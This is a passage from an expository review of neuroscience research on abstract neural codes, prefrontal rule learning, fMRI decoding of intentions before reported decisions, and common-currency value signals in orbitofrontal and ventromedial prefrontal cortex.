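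If we add a fourth neuron that fires two spikes (r = 2) for either rewarded stimulus, training the decoder on the blue stimuli gives the score s + m + 2r, with a threshold of 3. The blue square scores 6 and the blue diamond 0. The green diamond scores 4 and the green square 1, so the decoder classifies both correctly even though it was not trained on green stimuli.

Bernardi and colleagues turned this test into a measure called *cross-condition generalization performance*. They train a decoder on some conditions, test it on others, and average over the possible ways of dividing them. Ordinary decoding also tests on new trials, but these come from the conditions used in training. If a decoder for a variable generalizes better than it would with the conditions placed at random, they say that the population represents the variable in an *abstract format*. Such a code doesn't have to be low-dimensional.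 The four imaginary neurons allow generalization for reward and still let a decoder separate the stimuli by colour, by shape and by reward.

In one experiment, two monkeys learned two sets of instructions for the same four pictures. Each picture required the monkey either to release a button or to keep holding it, and a correct response earned juice for some pictures and nothing for others. After 50 to 70 trials, all the instructions changed at once, without a cue. The monkeys got the next picture wrong, but then did better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen since the change. They had evidently inferred that the whole set of instructions had changed.

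The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and the hippocampus, a temporal lobe structure important for memory. Just before each picture appeared, all three areas represented the context in an abstract format, while a decoder could still make most of the 35 possible splits. After the picture appeared, ordinary decoding of the context in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was about 90% accurate, but cross-condition generalization fell to chance. So the same population can hold a unified code for context at one moment and, less than a second later, a code that differs from picture to picture.

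On error trials, cross-condition generalization for context fell significantly in every area, by 0.07 to 0.11 on a scale where perfect performance is 1. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, nearly as much as generalization in the two frontal areas. This fall was not significant, but the estimates for ordinary decoding were about three times as uncertain. The result links errors to a less abstract code without ruling out that information about the context was also lost.

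Evidence from people points more strongly to the hippocampus. Salzman, Mamelak and colleagues recorded single neurons in the hippocampus, amygdala, medial frontal cortex and temporal lobe of neurosurgical patients doing an inference task. According to *The shape of our thoughts*, an account of the work by its researchers, the results suggest that the hippocampus is important for acquiring and using abstract knowledge quickly.

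### Learning an XOR rule from scratch

Most recordings begin after an animal has mastered its task, so they can't show how the code developed. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded from two macaques from the first session of a new task. The monkeys saw a colour, blue or green, and then a shape, a square or a diamond. Reward followed the XOR rule from the worked example. The shapes could also be narrow or broad, but this never affected reward. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen. Over several weeks, they looked away early more often on trials that would bring no reward, which showed that they had learned the rule.

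For each neuron, the researchers estimated three numbers from its firing rate:

firing = β₁ × colour + β₂ × shape + β₃ × XOR + noise

These numbers place the neuron at a point in a three-dimensional space, and two models predict different clouds of points. Under *random selectivity*, each neuron draws its three numbers independently, and the cloud is round. Under *minimal selectivity*, β₁ and β₂ are zero for every neuron, so the cloud is a line along the XOR axis. Wójcik and colleagues showed mathematically that the minimal code makes the XOR as readable as possible for a given amount of firing, since spikes that signal colour or shape separately use energy and don't help predict the reward. Artificial networks they trained with a penalty on firing ended up with the minimal code, while those trained without it kept a random one.

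The activity of the monkeys' neurons shifted from one pattern towards the other. The researchers recorded from 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex and divided the sessions into four stages. In the first stage, the cloud was indistinguishable from a round one, and a decoder could read out colour, shape and XOR. By the last stage, the cloud had stretched along the XOR axis, and the decoder read out colour, shape and width less accurately but XOR as well as before. Average accuracy over all 35 splits fell, and the share of the variance along the single most important direction rose from 47% to 58%. Fading interest in familiar pictures would not easily explain these changes, because it should have weakened the XOR signal too.

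A more serious alternative is that the neurons encode expected reward rather than a rule. In this task, the XOR of colour and shape is equivalent to expected reward, so a neuron that signals upcoming juice would look like a rule neuron. Reward coding would also explain why cross-condition generalization for the XOR rose strongly with learning.

Wójcik and colleagues dealt with this in a second experiment by adding two new colours. Pink, like blue, meant that a square would bring the reward, and khaki, like green, meant that a diamond would. The researchers then looked at activity after the colour had appeared but before the shape had. At that point the monkey couldn't know whether a reward was coming, only which shape would bring one. They call this information the context.

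A decoder could identify the context equally well early and late in learning. Early on, however, the neurons that distinguished blue from green were not the ones that distinguished pink from khaki (the correlation between the two preferences was −0.15, not significantly different from zero). By the last stage the correlation was 0.37, and a decoder trained on blue and green worked about as well on pink and khaki as one trained on pink and khaki. It also became harder to tell from the activity whether a colour was old or new, and the monkeys learned the new colours faster than they had learned the first pair. Expected reward can't explain these results, because no shape was shown in the preceding interval, so they are the study's best evidence that prefrontal neurons came to represent something abstract.

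At the start of the second experiment, the neurons mainly signalled whether a colour was old or new. They then went through a stage of random mixing before they settled on signalling the context. The code for the XOR was shared between the old and new colours from the beginning. Wójcik and colleagues attribute this to the shapes, which were the same for both pairs, but an existing signal for expected reward could also have produced the shared code.

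The researchers moved their electrodes before each session to find new neurons, so they compared different samples of cells rather than tracking individual neurons as they changed. They also pooled data from the two monkeys. A reanalysis of older recordings from four other monkeys gives the main result some independent support. Those monkeys reported whether two shapes matched, which is also an XOR problem, and earned a reward for either answer when it was correct. Prefrontal activity again moved towards the minimal pattern with training. The code for "same" or "different" in the number task of Viswanathan and colleagues was also low-dimensional.

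Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains why their results differ from those of Rigotti and colleagues, who found nearly maximal dimensionality in monkeys that already knew their task. Wójcik's monkeys trained on one complete task from the first day, and one feature was never relevant. Other laboratories often build a task up in parts, or switch between versions in which different features matter, so their animals have reason to keep encoding information they don't need at the moment. On this account, learning reduces the dimensionality of the prefrontal code when one structure covers everything the animal has to do, but the code stays high-dimensional when tasks conflict. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of training directly in the same monkeys.

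Animals can encode the same task in different ways. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* compares two monkeys that followed "stay" and "shift" cues with the same high accuracy. Their prefrontal activity was arranged differently, which could account for variations in how they behaved.

### Neurons that track progress towards a goal

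Rodents can learn a structure that links several goals. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) taught 13 mice to collect water from four places on a nine-location maze in a fixed order (A, B, C, D, then A again). Once a mouse had learned one set of places, the researchers chose another. Experienced mice knew that the sequence was a loop. On the first trial of a new set, they often went straight from D to A, although they had never made that journey for a reward.

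The researchers recorded from the medial frontal cortex in seven of the mice and found that 74% of the neurons were *goal-progress cells*, which fire at a certain fraction of the way to the next reward. A cell that fires halfway does so on short and long journeys alike, wherever the reward is, and speed, distance and elapsed time don't account for its firing. The cells kept firing at the same fraction of the way when the reward locations changed, and also when some mice moved on to loops with five rewards.

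Many of these cells also preferred one part of the sequence, such as the stretch between B and C. Only 24% of the cells kept this preference in a new task, close to the 25% expected by chance, whereas 78% kept it when the mouse returned to a task from earlier in the day. The medial frontal cortex therefore had no fixed neurons for "second goal" or "third goal".

El-Gaby and colleagues propose that each cell is tied to a specific event instead, such as a reward at location 6, and fires at a set distance after it in the sequence. One neuron fired about three quarters of a loop after a reward at that location, wherever the mouse had gone in between. A group of cells tied to the same event would act as a memory of it, with activity passing from cell to cell as the mouse collected rewards. When the activity completed the loop, it would prompt the mouse to return to where the event happened. Many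 such groups active at once would hold the whole route, and the mouse could take up a new sequence by starting the groups in a new order.

Several results agree with this model. When a cell was more active than usual at its own point in the loop, the mouse was more likely to return to the associated place, often tens of seconds later, even after the researchers controlled for the mouse's choices on the previous ten trials. Cells tied to the same event also kept their loop-like relations during sleep. But the model accounts for only part of the cells' behaviour. For a task the researchers had held back, it placed 39% of the cells in the right quarter of the loop, compared with 25% by chance.

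Goal-progress cells also appeared in an artificial agent with a different design, which Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) built in *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*. The agent has one level for the abstract sequence, another for the maze, and a learned table that matches each abstract goal to a place. Its upper level has explicit states for A, B, C and D, which El-Gaby and colleagues did not find in mice, so finding goal-progress cells doesn't settle how a brain stores the sequence.

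### Shared variables and shared objectives

The codes that generalized in these experiments represent which shape will be rewarded, which context applies, and how close the next reward is. An animal could use these facts to pursue quite different goals. Goal-progress cells generalize across goals because they don't represent which goal the animal is pursuing. In the model of El-Gaby and colleagues, many separate groups of neurons carry the information about the goal locations. The choice direction that Mante and colleagues found is common to two rules, but it represents the animal's output, an eye movement to one of two targets, rather than its purpose.

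The same neurons can also carry signals about both value and the task. In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues recorded from rats that learned how food sources run out and recover. Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex encoded a mix of the task's structure and the options' value, and their joint activity patterns generalized across task conditions. Learning the rule changed how these patterns updated value after each outcome. This comes closer to a code for the animal's goal, but the rats, like the monkeys and mice in the other studies, worked for reward throughout. The experimenters varied the rules, pictures and routes but kept the objective the same.

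A test of a centralized objective would have to vary the objective and the rule separately. Researchers could train a decoder to tell whether an animal is seeking food or water while it follows one rule, then test the decoder while the animal follows another. If the decoder still worked, they could shift neural activity along the direction it had found and see whether the animal changed its goal under both rules. The goal dimension that Richman and colleagues found in mice would be a natural candidate for this test, but their mice followed only one rule.

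## Reading intentions and upcoming choices from human brain activity

Researchers can ask a person to choose a rule in private and reveal it later, which they can't easily do with a monkey. They can then check whether brain activity recorded before the person reveals the rule predicts which one they chose. Most of these studies combine fMRI with a trained classifier.

### How researchers decode a choice

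Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, scanned eight people who chose between adding and subtracting. When the word "select" appeared, the person secretly picked one operation. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, two numbers appeared, followed by a screen with four possible answers, of which one was right for addition, one for subtraction, and two were wrong. The person pressed a button to pick an answer, and that answer revealed the earlier choice. The positions of the answers varied at random, so nobody could prepare a particular finger movement during the delay.

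The decoding went as follows:

1. The scanner measured activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The researchers took each voxel together with its neighbours, a ball of roughly 120 voxels known as a searchlight.
2. They labelled the activity during each delay with the choice the person later revealed. For each of eight scanning runs, they then estimated one typical pattern for addition and one for subtraction.
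3. They trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of pattern apart, using seven of the runs.
4. They tested it on the two patterns from the eighth run, and repeated the process until each run had served as the test.
5. They compared the average accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing, then moved the searchlight to the next voxel.

The fourth step is essential because, with about 120 measurements per pattern and only 14 patterns to learn from, a linear classifier can separate the training patterns perfectly even if they are pure noise. AI researchers call much the same procedure probing when they apply it to a language model's internal activity.

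A pattern of activity can carry information about a choice even when the total activity does not. Suppose one voxel reads 3 before addition and 1 before subtraction, while its neighbour reads 1 and 3. The total is 4 in both cases, but the first voxel's reading minus the second's is +2 for addition and −2 for subtraction. Haynes and colleagues found that patterns in the medial prefrontal cortex carried information about the choice, although overall activity there was about the same for the two operations.

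Accuracy was highest, at 71%, in the front part of the medial prefrontal cortex. Once the person began the calculation, accuracy there fell to chance and a region further back became informative. Parts of the lateral prefrontal cortex also predicted the choice during the delay, but less accurately. Since 71% is the best result from a search over many locations, it is probably higher than the accuracy in a new group of people would be. The participants had already made their choice and knew what it was, so the experiment concerns how the brain holds an intention, not how the intention arises.

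### Predicting choices before people report making them

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues looked for brain signals that came before a decision. People watched a stream of letters that changed every half second, pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. They reported making 88.6% of their decisions within the second before the press. The presses came 21.6 seconds into the trial on average, leaving a long stretch of earlier activity to analyse.

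The researchers trained separate classifiers for successive moments before and after the decision. Seven seconds before the decision, activity in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the prefrontal cortex, predicted which button the person would choose. Blood flow lags behind neural firing, so Soon and colleagues estimate that the neural activity occurred up to ten seconds before the decision. Activity in and around the precuneus, on the inner surface of the parietal lobe, also predicted the choice. Neither region became more active overall. Activity in the *supplementary motor area*, which helps to plan movements, and in an area just in front of it predicted when the person would decide, up to five seconds ahead, but not which button.

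Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using UItra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and voxels one millimetre across. They scanned only the frontopolar cortex, in 12 people, and excluded one whose choices were unbalanced and very slow. Accuracy first exceeded chance about 7.5 seconds before the reported decision and peaked at 57% just before it. The replication is only partial, because the predictive spot was in the left hemisphere and the original was in the right. On questionnaires, participants described their choices as spontaneous, and none recalled thinking about them in advance.

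Pressing a button is a movement, so early signals might reflect preparation to move one hand. *Predicting free choices for abstract intentions* (2013), by Soon, He and colleagues, therefore returned to addition and subtraction. Four seconds before people reported choosing an operation, activity in the medial prefrontal and parietal cortex predicted which one they would choose. The average accuracy was 60% in 17 participants selected from 34, according to *Flipping a coin in your head without monitoring outcomes* (2013), by Lages, Boyle and Jaworska. Soon's dissertation, *The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions*, reports about 60% accuracy for all three experiments on early prediction.

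### What 60% accuracy means

A classifier that correctly predicted 60 of 100 left or right button presses seven seconds ahead would get about 10 more right than guessing. By the information measure Pohl and colleagues use, 60% accuracy recovers about 0.03 bits of the one bit in the choice, compared with 0.53 bits at 90% accuracy. At least three different situations would produce 60% accuracy.

| State of the brain seven seconds before the decision | Correct predictions out of 100 |
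|---|---|
| The choice is settled on 20 trials, which the classifier reads perfectly, and open on the other 80 | 20 + (80 × 0.5) = 60 |
| The choice is open on every trial, but the brain leans slightly to one side, and that side wins 60% of the time | 100 × 0.6 = 60 |
| The choice is settled on every trial, but the scan is so noisy that the classifier reads it correctly only 60% of the time | 100 × 0.6 = 60 |

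The score alone can't distinguish a settled intention from a slight leaning that the person may yet go against.

The published accuracies are also for several presses combined. Bode and colleagues tested their classifier on one pattern per button per run, and a run contained about 11 presses, so each pattern combined five or six of them. Combining presses reduces noise. If the noise in each press is independent, 57% accuracy for averages of five presses corresponds to about 53% for a single press, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

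When researchers search many brain locations, some may also appear to predict choices by luck. Coin-flip guesses would get at least 60 out of 100 choices right about 3% of the time, so a search of 10,000 uninformative locations would turn up roughly 280 with at least 60% accuracy. The 2008 and 2011 studies corrected for this statistically, so chance is not the main objection to them.

### Predicting from previous choices

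People are poor at behaving randomly. When they try, they switch between two options about 60% of the time, so their last choice helps to predict the next one. Lages and colleagues illustrate this with a sequence of ten choices between addition (A) and subtraction (S):

S, A, A, A, S, A, S, A, S, S

Each letter appears five times, but three of the five choices that follow an A are S, and three of the four that follow an S are A. Always predicting a switch would therefore be right six times out of nine. Counting the first choice as a guess worth half a point gives 6.5 out of 10, or 65%. This overstates the method's accuracy, because the rule comes from the same choices that it predicts. But Lages and Jaworska had also repeated the tasks from 2007 and 2008 without a scanner and trained a classifier on people's previous responses. Its accuracy was 61.6% for addition and subtraction and 64.1%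 for the choice of button.

A brain classifier could therefore succeed by picking up a lingering trace of the last choice. In their reply, Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, accept that the previous choice predicted the next one in their own data, with an accuracy of 62–64%. They argue, however, that a trace would have to be implausibly clear to explain their results. Suppose the previous choice predicts the next with 63% accuracy, and the classifier reads the previous choice correctly with probability q. Its accuracy for the next choice is then

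0.63q + 0.37(1 − q)

To reach 60%, q would have to be about 0.88, so the brain activity should reveal the previous choice far better than the upcoming one. The researchers tested this by relabelling each pattern with the choice from the trial before, and they could not decode that choice. Accuracy was also significantly higher for the upcoming choice than for the previous one.

This is good evidence against the idea that the classifier read a memory of the last choice. It is less conclusive about influences that build up over several trials, because the test shifted the labels by only one trial. Soon and his co-authors say that neighbouring trials must be causally linked in some way, since choices don't arise from nothing.

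### Drifting noise

Another objection comes from research on the *readiness potential*, a slow change in voltage at the scalp before a voluntary movement. In experiments by Benjamin Libet and colleagues in 1983, it began about 550 milliseconds before people moved a wrist, and about 350 milliseconds before they reported deciding to move. Many readers concluded that the brain had already decided. Lavazza (2016), in *Free Will and Neuroscience*, describes an alternative explanation by Schurger and colleagues, in which the slow change comes largely from background noise.

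In their model, a weak urge to move pushes a quantity x upwards while a leak pulls it back, and the person moves when x crosses a threshold. A simplified version is

new x = x + I − kx + noise

If the push I is 1 and the leak k is 0.1, x hovers around 10, where the push and the leak cancel out. With a threshold of 12, only an upward run of noise can trigger a movement. Researchers line up their recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Because every recording ends with x reaching the threshold, the average rises smoothly beforehand, even though no decision had been made when the rise began. Averaging temperature records lined up on the hottest day of each summer would likewise show warming before that day.

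The model predicts that when people must respond at once to an unexpected signal, they will be fastest if the noise already happens to be near the threshold. Schurger and colleagues found that fast responses did follow a slow voltage change like the readiness potential, although people could not have known the signal was coming.

The model explains when people move, but to explain the fMRI results, noise would also have to bias the choice between left and right, as in the second row of the table. Bode and colleagues accept that random activity could do this shortly before a choice but think it less likely over many seconds. The simplified model supports their view for fast noise. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, a fluctuation shrinks to 0.9⁷⁰ of its original size, or less than 0.1%, after seven seconds. Only much slower drift could account for such early prediction. Bode and colleagues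 acknowledge that slow carry-over between trials could contribute.

Recordings from monkeys show that such a bias can arise in single neurons, at least over short periods. *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* (Funahashi, 2017) reviews experiments in which monkeys chose among identical targets with the same reward. Irregular firing in prefrontal neurons just before the targets appeared strengthened the neurons' response to one target and made the monkey more likely to choose it. On this account, the early signal may influence the choice but is not yet an intention.

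### Weak signals from the prefrontal cortex

Frontal areas are more active when people choose for themselves than when they are told what to choose. Si, Rowe and Zhang (2021), in *Functional localization and categorization of intentional decisions in humans*, pooled 35 experiments with 633 participants that compared these conditions, and found the most consistent increase in the medial frontal cortex. But a region can be more active during a choice even if its fMRI signal doesn't reveal which option the person will take.

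In *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals*, Ruiz, Lee and colleagues (2024) used an arrow to show ten people which hand they would soon imagine moving, then had them wait before starting. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex distinguished waiting from rest with 74.8% accuracy, but left from right with only 51.8%. Accuracy for left versus right was also 51.8% in the frontopolar cortex, but it reached 63.1% in the posterior parietal cortex and 61.9% in the premotor cortex.

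The arrangement of prefrontal neurons could explain the low scores. Wallis, Anderson and Miller often found neurons with opposite rule preferences on a single electrode, and opposite preferences within one voxel would largely cancel out. The air-filled sinuses behind the forehead also distort fMRI signals from the frontopolar cortex. Ruiz and colleagues blurred their images before decoding, which would have weakened the fine patterns that Bode and colleagues relied on.

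The difference might also arise because Ruiz and colleagues told people which hand to use, whereas the earlier studies let them choose. Wisniewski, Goschke and Haynes (2016) offer some evidence against that explanation in *Similar coding of freely chosen and externally cued intentions in a fronto-parietal network*. They trained a classifier on one kind of intention and tested it on the other, much like the cross-condition test of Bernardi and colleagues. The fronto-parietal network represented an intention in a similar way whether the person had chosen it or a cue had specified it.

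Electrical recordings give less support for very early prediction. Jeay Bizot (2023) found general preparatory activity a second or more before people spontaneously pressed a button, but could not predict which button they would press until very close to the movement. Such recordings have poor spatial resolution, so they could miss a fine-grained frontopolar pattern.

### The felt moment of intending

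Researchers need to know when a person felt they made a decision to say that a brain signal came before it, and people's reports of this timing are not entirely reliable. Lavazza describes an experiment by Banks and Isham in which a sound followed each button press by 5 to 60 milliseconds. The later the sound, the later people placed their intention to press. Errors of this size hardly matter when a signal precedes the reported decision by seven seconds, but they do when it precedes it by a few hundred milliseconds.

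Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, compared neural activity more directly with the moment a person feels an intention to move. Their participant was a 27-year-old man with a spinal injury who had 96 electrodes in the hand area of his primary motor cortex. When a decoder detected that he intended to close his hand, a device stimulated his forearm muscles, and his hand squeezed a ball. He watched a clock and reported when he had felt the intention or when his hand had moved. The researchers could also move his hand when he had no intention of moving it, or detect an intention and leave the hand still.

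The decoder's output for intended and unintended movements diverged about 1,100 milliseconds before the hand moved. The man reported feeling the intention to move about 600 milliseconds before the movement. The average firing of neurons near the electrodes rose sharply at almost the same time as the reported intention, with an uncertainty of about ±120 milliseconds. Information about the intention was therefore available to the decoder roughly half a second before the time at which he reported feeling it.

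The exact times are less certain. The man also reported his hand movements about half a second too early. If his reports of intentions were off by the same amount, he felt the intention close to the time of the movement, and its match with the rise in firing was a coincidence. When the researchers left his hand still, he reported the intention as occurring about 200 milliseconds earlier, so his reports depended partly on what happened afterwards. The number of spikes before the movement was correlated with the reported time of the intention in 8 of 66 single neurons, when about three would be expected by chance.

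Recordings from single neurons can also predict behaviour much better than fMRI. In a 2011 study by Fried and colleagues that Lavazza reviews, 12 patients moved a finger whenever they wished. The activity of 256 neurons in the supplementary motor area predicted an impending decision with over 80% accuracy, 700 milliseconds before the patients reported making it. This activity predicted that a movement was coming rather than a choice between two options.

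The content of an intention can be decoded from more recent recordings. In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Bougou, Pramod and colleagues (2026) recorded from the upper parietal cortex of two people with paralysis. Groups of neurons there encoded which hand action a participant intended. The same groups responded when a participant judged whether a tower of blocks would fall, and they signalled in advance whether a moving object would hit another. Decoding an intention accurately from neurons therefore doesn't mean that they are specialized for intentions.

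### The goal behind the choice

The participants in Haynes and colleagues' study were choosing between rules, because the outcome was the same whether they added or subtracted. The researchers nevertheless call the two operations "covert goals". The outcome was also the same whether participants pressed the left or right button. The options were made equivalent on purpose, so that nothing would favour one over the other, and the classifiers therefore had no difference in goals to detect.

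*Neural coding of prior expectations in hierarchical intention inference* distinguishes basic intentions, such as grasping an object, from superordinate ones, such as quenching thirst. A person may pick up a glass to drink from it or to clear the table, and a decoder that recognizes only the grasp would give the same output in both cases. Choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later come closer to revealing a goal, because the options differ in what the person will get.

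A cross-condition test could separate the goal from the action. If a classifier has learned to recognize the goal of drinking when people reach for a glass, it should still recognize that goal when they bend down to a water fountain.

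## Evidence for a common-currency value signal

When options offer different goods, the brain has to compare things that share no physical unit. A monkey may have to choose between a little grape juice and a lot of apple juice, or a person between money and rest. The brain could assign each option a value and choose the highest, but this works only if all the values are on one scale, or common currency. It could instead store a preference for each pair of goods, but 20 goods make 190 pairs, and a 21st would add 20 more.

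### What an economist can infer from choices

Economists infer values from behaviour alone. Their central requirement is *transitivity*, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Suppose a person takes an apple over a banana, a banana over a pear, and a pear over an apple. The first two choices require the apple to have a higher value than the pear, but the third requires it to have a lower one, so no set of values fits all three. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, state that a value function can describe someone's choices if and only if their preferences are transitive.

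Such a function describes behaviour and need not exist in the brain. A person who had memorized a consistent list of pairwise preferences would make the same choices as one who compared values.

A ranking also doesn't show how much better one option is than another. To measure that, economists vary the amounts until the chooser is indifferent. If someone is equally happy with one scoop of chocolate ice cream or two of vanilla, a scoop of chocolate is worth two scoops of vanilla. Applying the same ratio to larger amounts assumes that value grows in proportion to quantity.

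### Grape juice and apple juice

In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad applied this method to monkeys while recording neurons in the OFC. The monkeys chose between two juices in amounts that varied from trial to trial. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) describes a monkey that prefers grape juice to apple juice, but chooses each half the time when offered one drop of grape or three of apple. One drop of grape is therefore worth three of apple. If the monkey is offered two drops of grape or five of apple, it should usually take the grape, because two drops of grape are worth six of apple.

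Choices near the indifference point vary, so researchers estimate the point by fitting a curve to many trials. A typical one is

P(A) = (3a)ᵏ / [(3a)ᵏ + bᵏ]

where P(A) is the probability of taking A, a and b are the amounts on offer, 3 is the relative value of A, and k measures how consistent the monkey is. If k is 5, the monkey takes 2A over 5B about 71% of the time, but takes 1A over 6B only 3% of the time.

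Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three types of neuron. *Offer-value* neurons track the value of one particular juice, whether or not the monkey takes it. *Chosen-value* neurons track the value of whichever juice the monkey takes. *Chosen-good* neurons signal which juice the monkey takes, regardless of the amount. In the table, all values are in drops of juice B.

| Options | Monkey takes | Offer value of A | Offer value of B | Chosen value | Chosen good |
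|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 3B | A | 3 | 3 | 3 | A |
| 1A or 3B | B | 3 | 3 | 3 | B |
| 2A or 5B | A | 6 | 5 | 6 | A |
| 1A or 6B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | B |

The last two rows show why chosen-value neurons suggest a common currency. These neurons fire at the same rate for two drops of grape juice and six of apple juice, even though the two options differ in taste and volume. The rate matches a value scale that the researchers had worked out from the monkey's choices. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, these three variables explained the recorded neurons' activity better than many others, including the total value of the two juices and the difference between their values.

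The neurons' activity did not depend on location or movement. A neuron that tracked the value of apple juice responded the same way whether the juice was on the left or the right, and chosen-value neurons responded the same way whichever direction the monkey had to look to get its juice. These neurons therefore differ from those that only prepare an eye movement toward a valuable reward.

Chosen-value neurons come closer to representing an animal's goal than the rule neurons of earlier experiments do, but they signal only how much the outcome is worth. If a goal is an outcome, the chosen-good neurons are needed to identify it. Chosen-value neurons also cannot supply the input to the comparison, because their firing depends on its result. That input would have to come from offer-value neurons, each of which responds to only one juice. For these neurons to share a common scale, the firing of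 the grape neurons would have to be comparable to that of the apple neurons.

Other experiments tested trade-offs beyond flavour and amount. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe work by Roesch and Olson in which OFC neurons responded in opposite directions to the amount of juice and the delay before it arrived, as they would if they encoded a single value. In Watson and Platt's experiment, male monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females, and OFC activity followed the value that these choices implied. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* comes closer to the problem of weighing juice against rest, because some options required a more effortful action. Neurons in the OFC encoded offer values that took this effort into account. Neurons in the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex did not encode offer values but, unlike OFC neurons, did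 encode the eye movement the monkey made.

### Changing the alternatives and the range

A neuron that encodes how much a monkey values apple juice should respond the same way whether the alternative is grape juice or water, whereas the response of a neuron that encodes a preference should depend on the alternative. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) tested this in the orbitofrontal cortex with three juices, A, B and C, offered two at a time in varying amounts. The monkeys generally preferred A to B, B to C and A to C. The neurons' responses to B were typically the same whether the alternative was A or C, a property called *menu invariance*.

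Menu invariance could explain why choices are usually transitive. If each juice's value stays the same whatever the alternative, and a monkey always takes the juice with the higher value, it cannot choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Transitive choices do not prove menu invariance, however, because values could shift with the menu without reversing any preference. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that economists can design choices in which people reliably violate transitivity, and suggest testing whether menu invariance in the OFC has similar limits.

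OFC neurons show *range adaptation*, meaning that the steepness of their response to value is inversely proportional to the range of values currently available. A person may choose between ice creams one minute and cars the next, and a neuron that used one fixed scale for both would barely distinguish one ice cream from another. The neurons partially adapt from one trial to the next, but full adaptation seems to take at least 10 to 20 trials.

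With range adaptation, a circuit that compares raw firing rates can pick the less valuable juice. Suppose offers of both juices are worth 0 to 6 units, and the offer-value neurons for each fire 0 to 12 spikes per second, or 2 spikes per second for each unit of value. If the experimenter doubles the range for A, the A neurons adapt to 1 spike per second per unit. An offer of A worth 6 units now produces 6 spikes per second, while an offer of B worth 5 units produces 10, so the circuit would pick B even though A is worth more.

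*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that monkeys' preferences stayed the same when the range of values changed, so something in the decision circuit must correct for the neurons' adaptation to that range. A decoder trained on offer-value neurons in one block of trials would misestimate values in a block with a different range unless it made a similar correction. If there is a unified value code, it therefore exists at the level of the circuit rather than in the firing rate of each neuron.

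### Value in human brain scans

In *Evidence for a Common Representation of Decision Values for Dissimilar Goods*, Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009) scanned people with fMRI while they made real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in the vmPFC correlated with how much a person valued each kind of good, and activity in a single area within it correlated with value for all three. Levy and Glimcher (2012) conducted a meta-analysis of 13 fMRI studies and identified a part of the vmPFC and adjoining OFC as the main area where value signals for different kinds of reward overlap.

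*Overlapping Responses for the Expectation of Juice and Money Rewards* found that value signals for the two rewards overlapped only partly in the vmPFC. They also overlapped in the right anterior insula, a region deep in the side of the brain, where activity fell as the expected reward rose. A search limited to areas whose activity rises with value could therefore miss some areas that carry information about it.

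Overlap in a scan doesn't establish a shared code, so researchers have also tested whether a value decoder trained on one kind of good works on another. Cross, Webb and O'Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, describe earlier pattern analyses that found both shared and separate codes. One part of the medial prefrontal cortex had a value code that did not depend on the category of the good. The medial OFC, below it, had separate codes for the value of food, towards the back, and the value of consumer goods, further forward.

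Cross and colleagues used the same approach to study how the brain values two things together. Fourteen people, each with $20 to spend, bid for snacks, meals and other goods, singly and in pairs. If the researchers selected a bid at the end, a computer drew a random price. Participants who had bid at least that much bought the goods at that price, so their best strategy was to bid exactly what the goods were worth to them.

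People valued a pair at less than the sum of its parts. On average,

value of pair = 0.83 + 0.73 × (value of first item) + 0.73 × (value of second item)

Two different items worth $4 each were therefore worth about $6.67 together instead of $8, and two copies of the same $4 item were worth about $5.86. If juice behaves the same way, two drops of A are worth slightly less than twice one drop, and the choice between 2A and 5B is closer than 6 to 5.

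The participants then chose between these goods and a sum of money in the scanner, over three days and more than 900 trials each. In several areas, mostly in the lateral and upper medial prefrontal cortex, a decoder trained on single items predicted the value of pairs, and one trained on pairs predicted the value of single items. In the vmPFC and OFC, which most researchers associate with a common currency, a decoder trained on single items predicted the value of pairs, but not the reverse. Cross and colleagues found no region that represented the value of pairs but not single items.

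The scale of the signal did change between the two conditions. Activity in the vmPFC fitted a person's bids better after the researchers rescaled the bids separately for single items and pairs. Bids for single foods averaged $3.34 (standard deviation $3.30), and bids for pairs of foods averaged $5.96 (standard deviation $4.44). A bid of $6 is therefore 0.8 standard deviations above average for a single food but almost exactly average for a pair. The signal would be stronger for the single food, although the person would pay the same for either.

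This result is compatible with successful decoding, because Cross and colleagues scored their decoder by the correlation between predicted and actual values, which does not depend on scale. Single items and pairs came in random order, so the rescaling must have happened within a trial, which is faster than the full range adaptation measured in monkeys. Cross and colleagues conclude that the brain uses a general value code but not a context-invariant common currency. However, a stricter test would have participants choose between a single item and a pair, because without such choices they had no need to put the two on the same scale.

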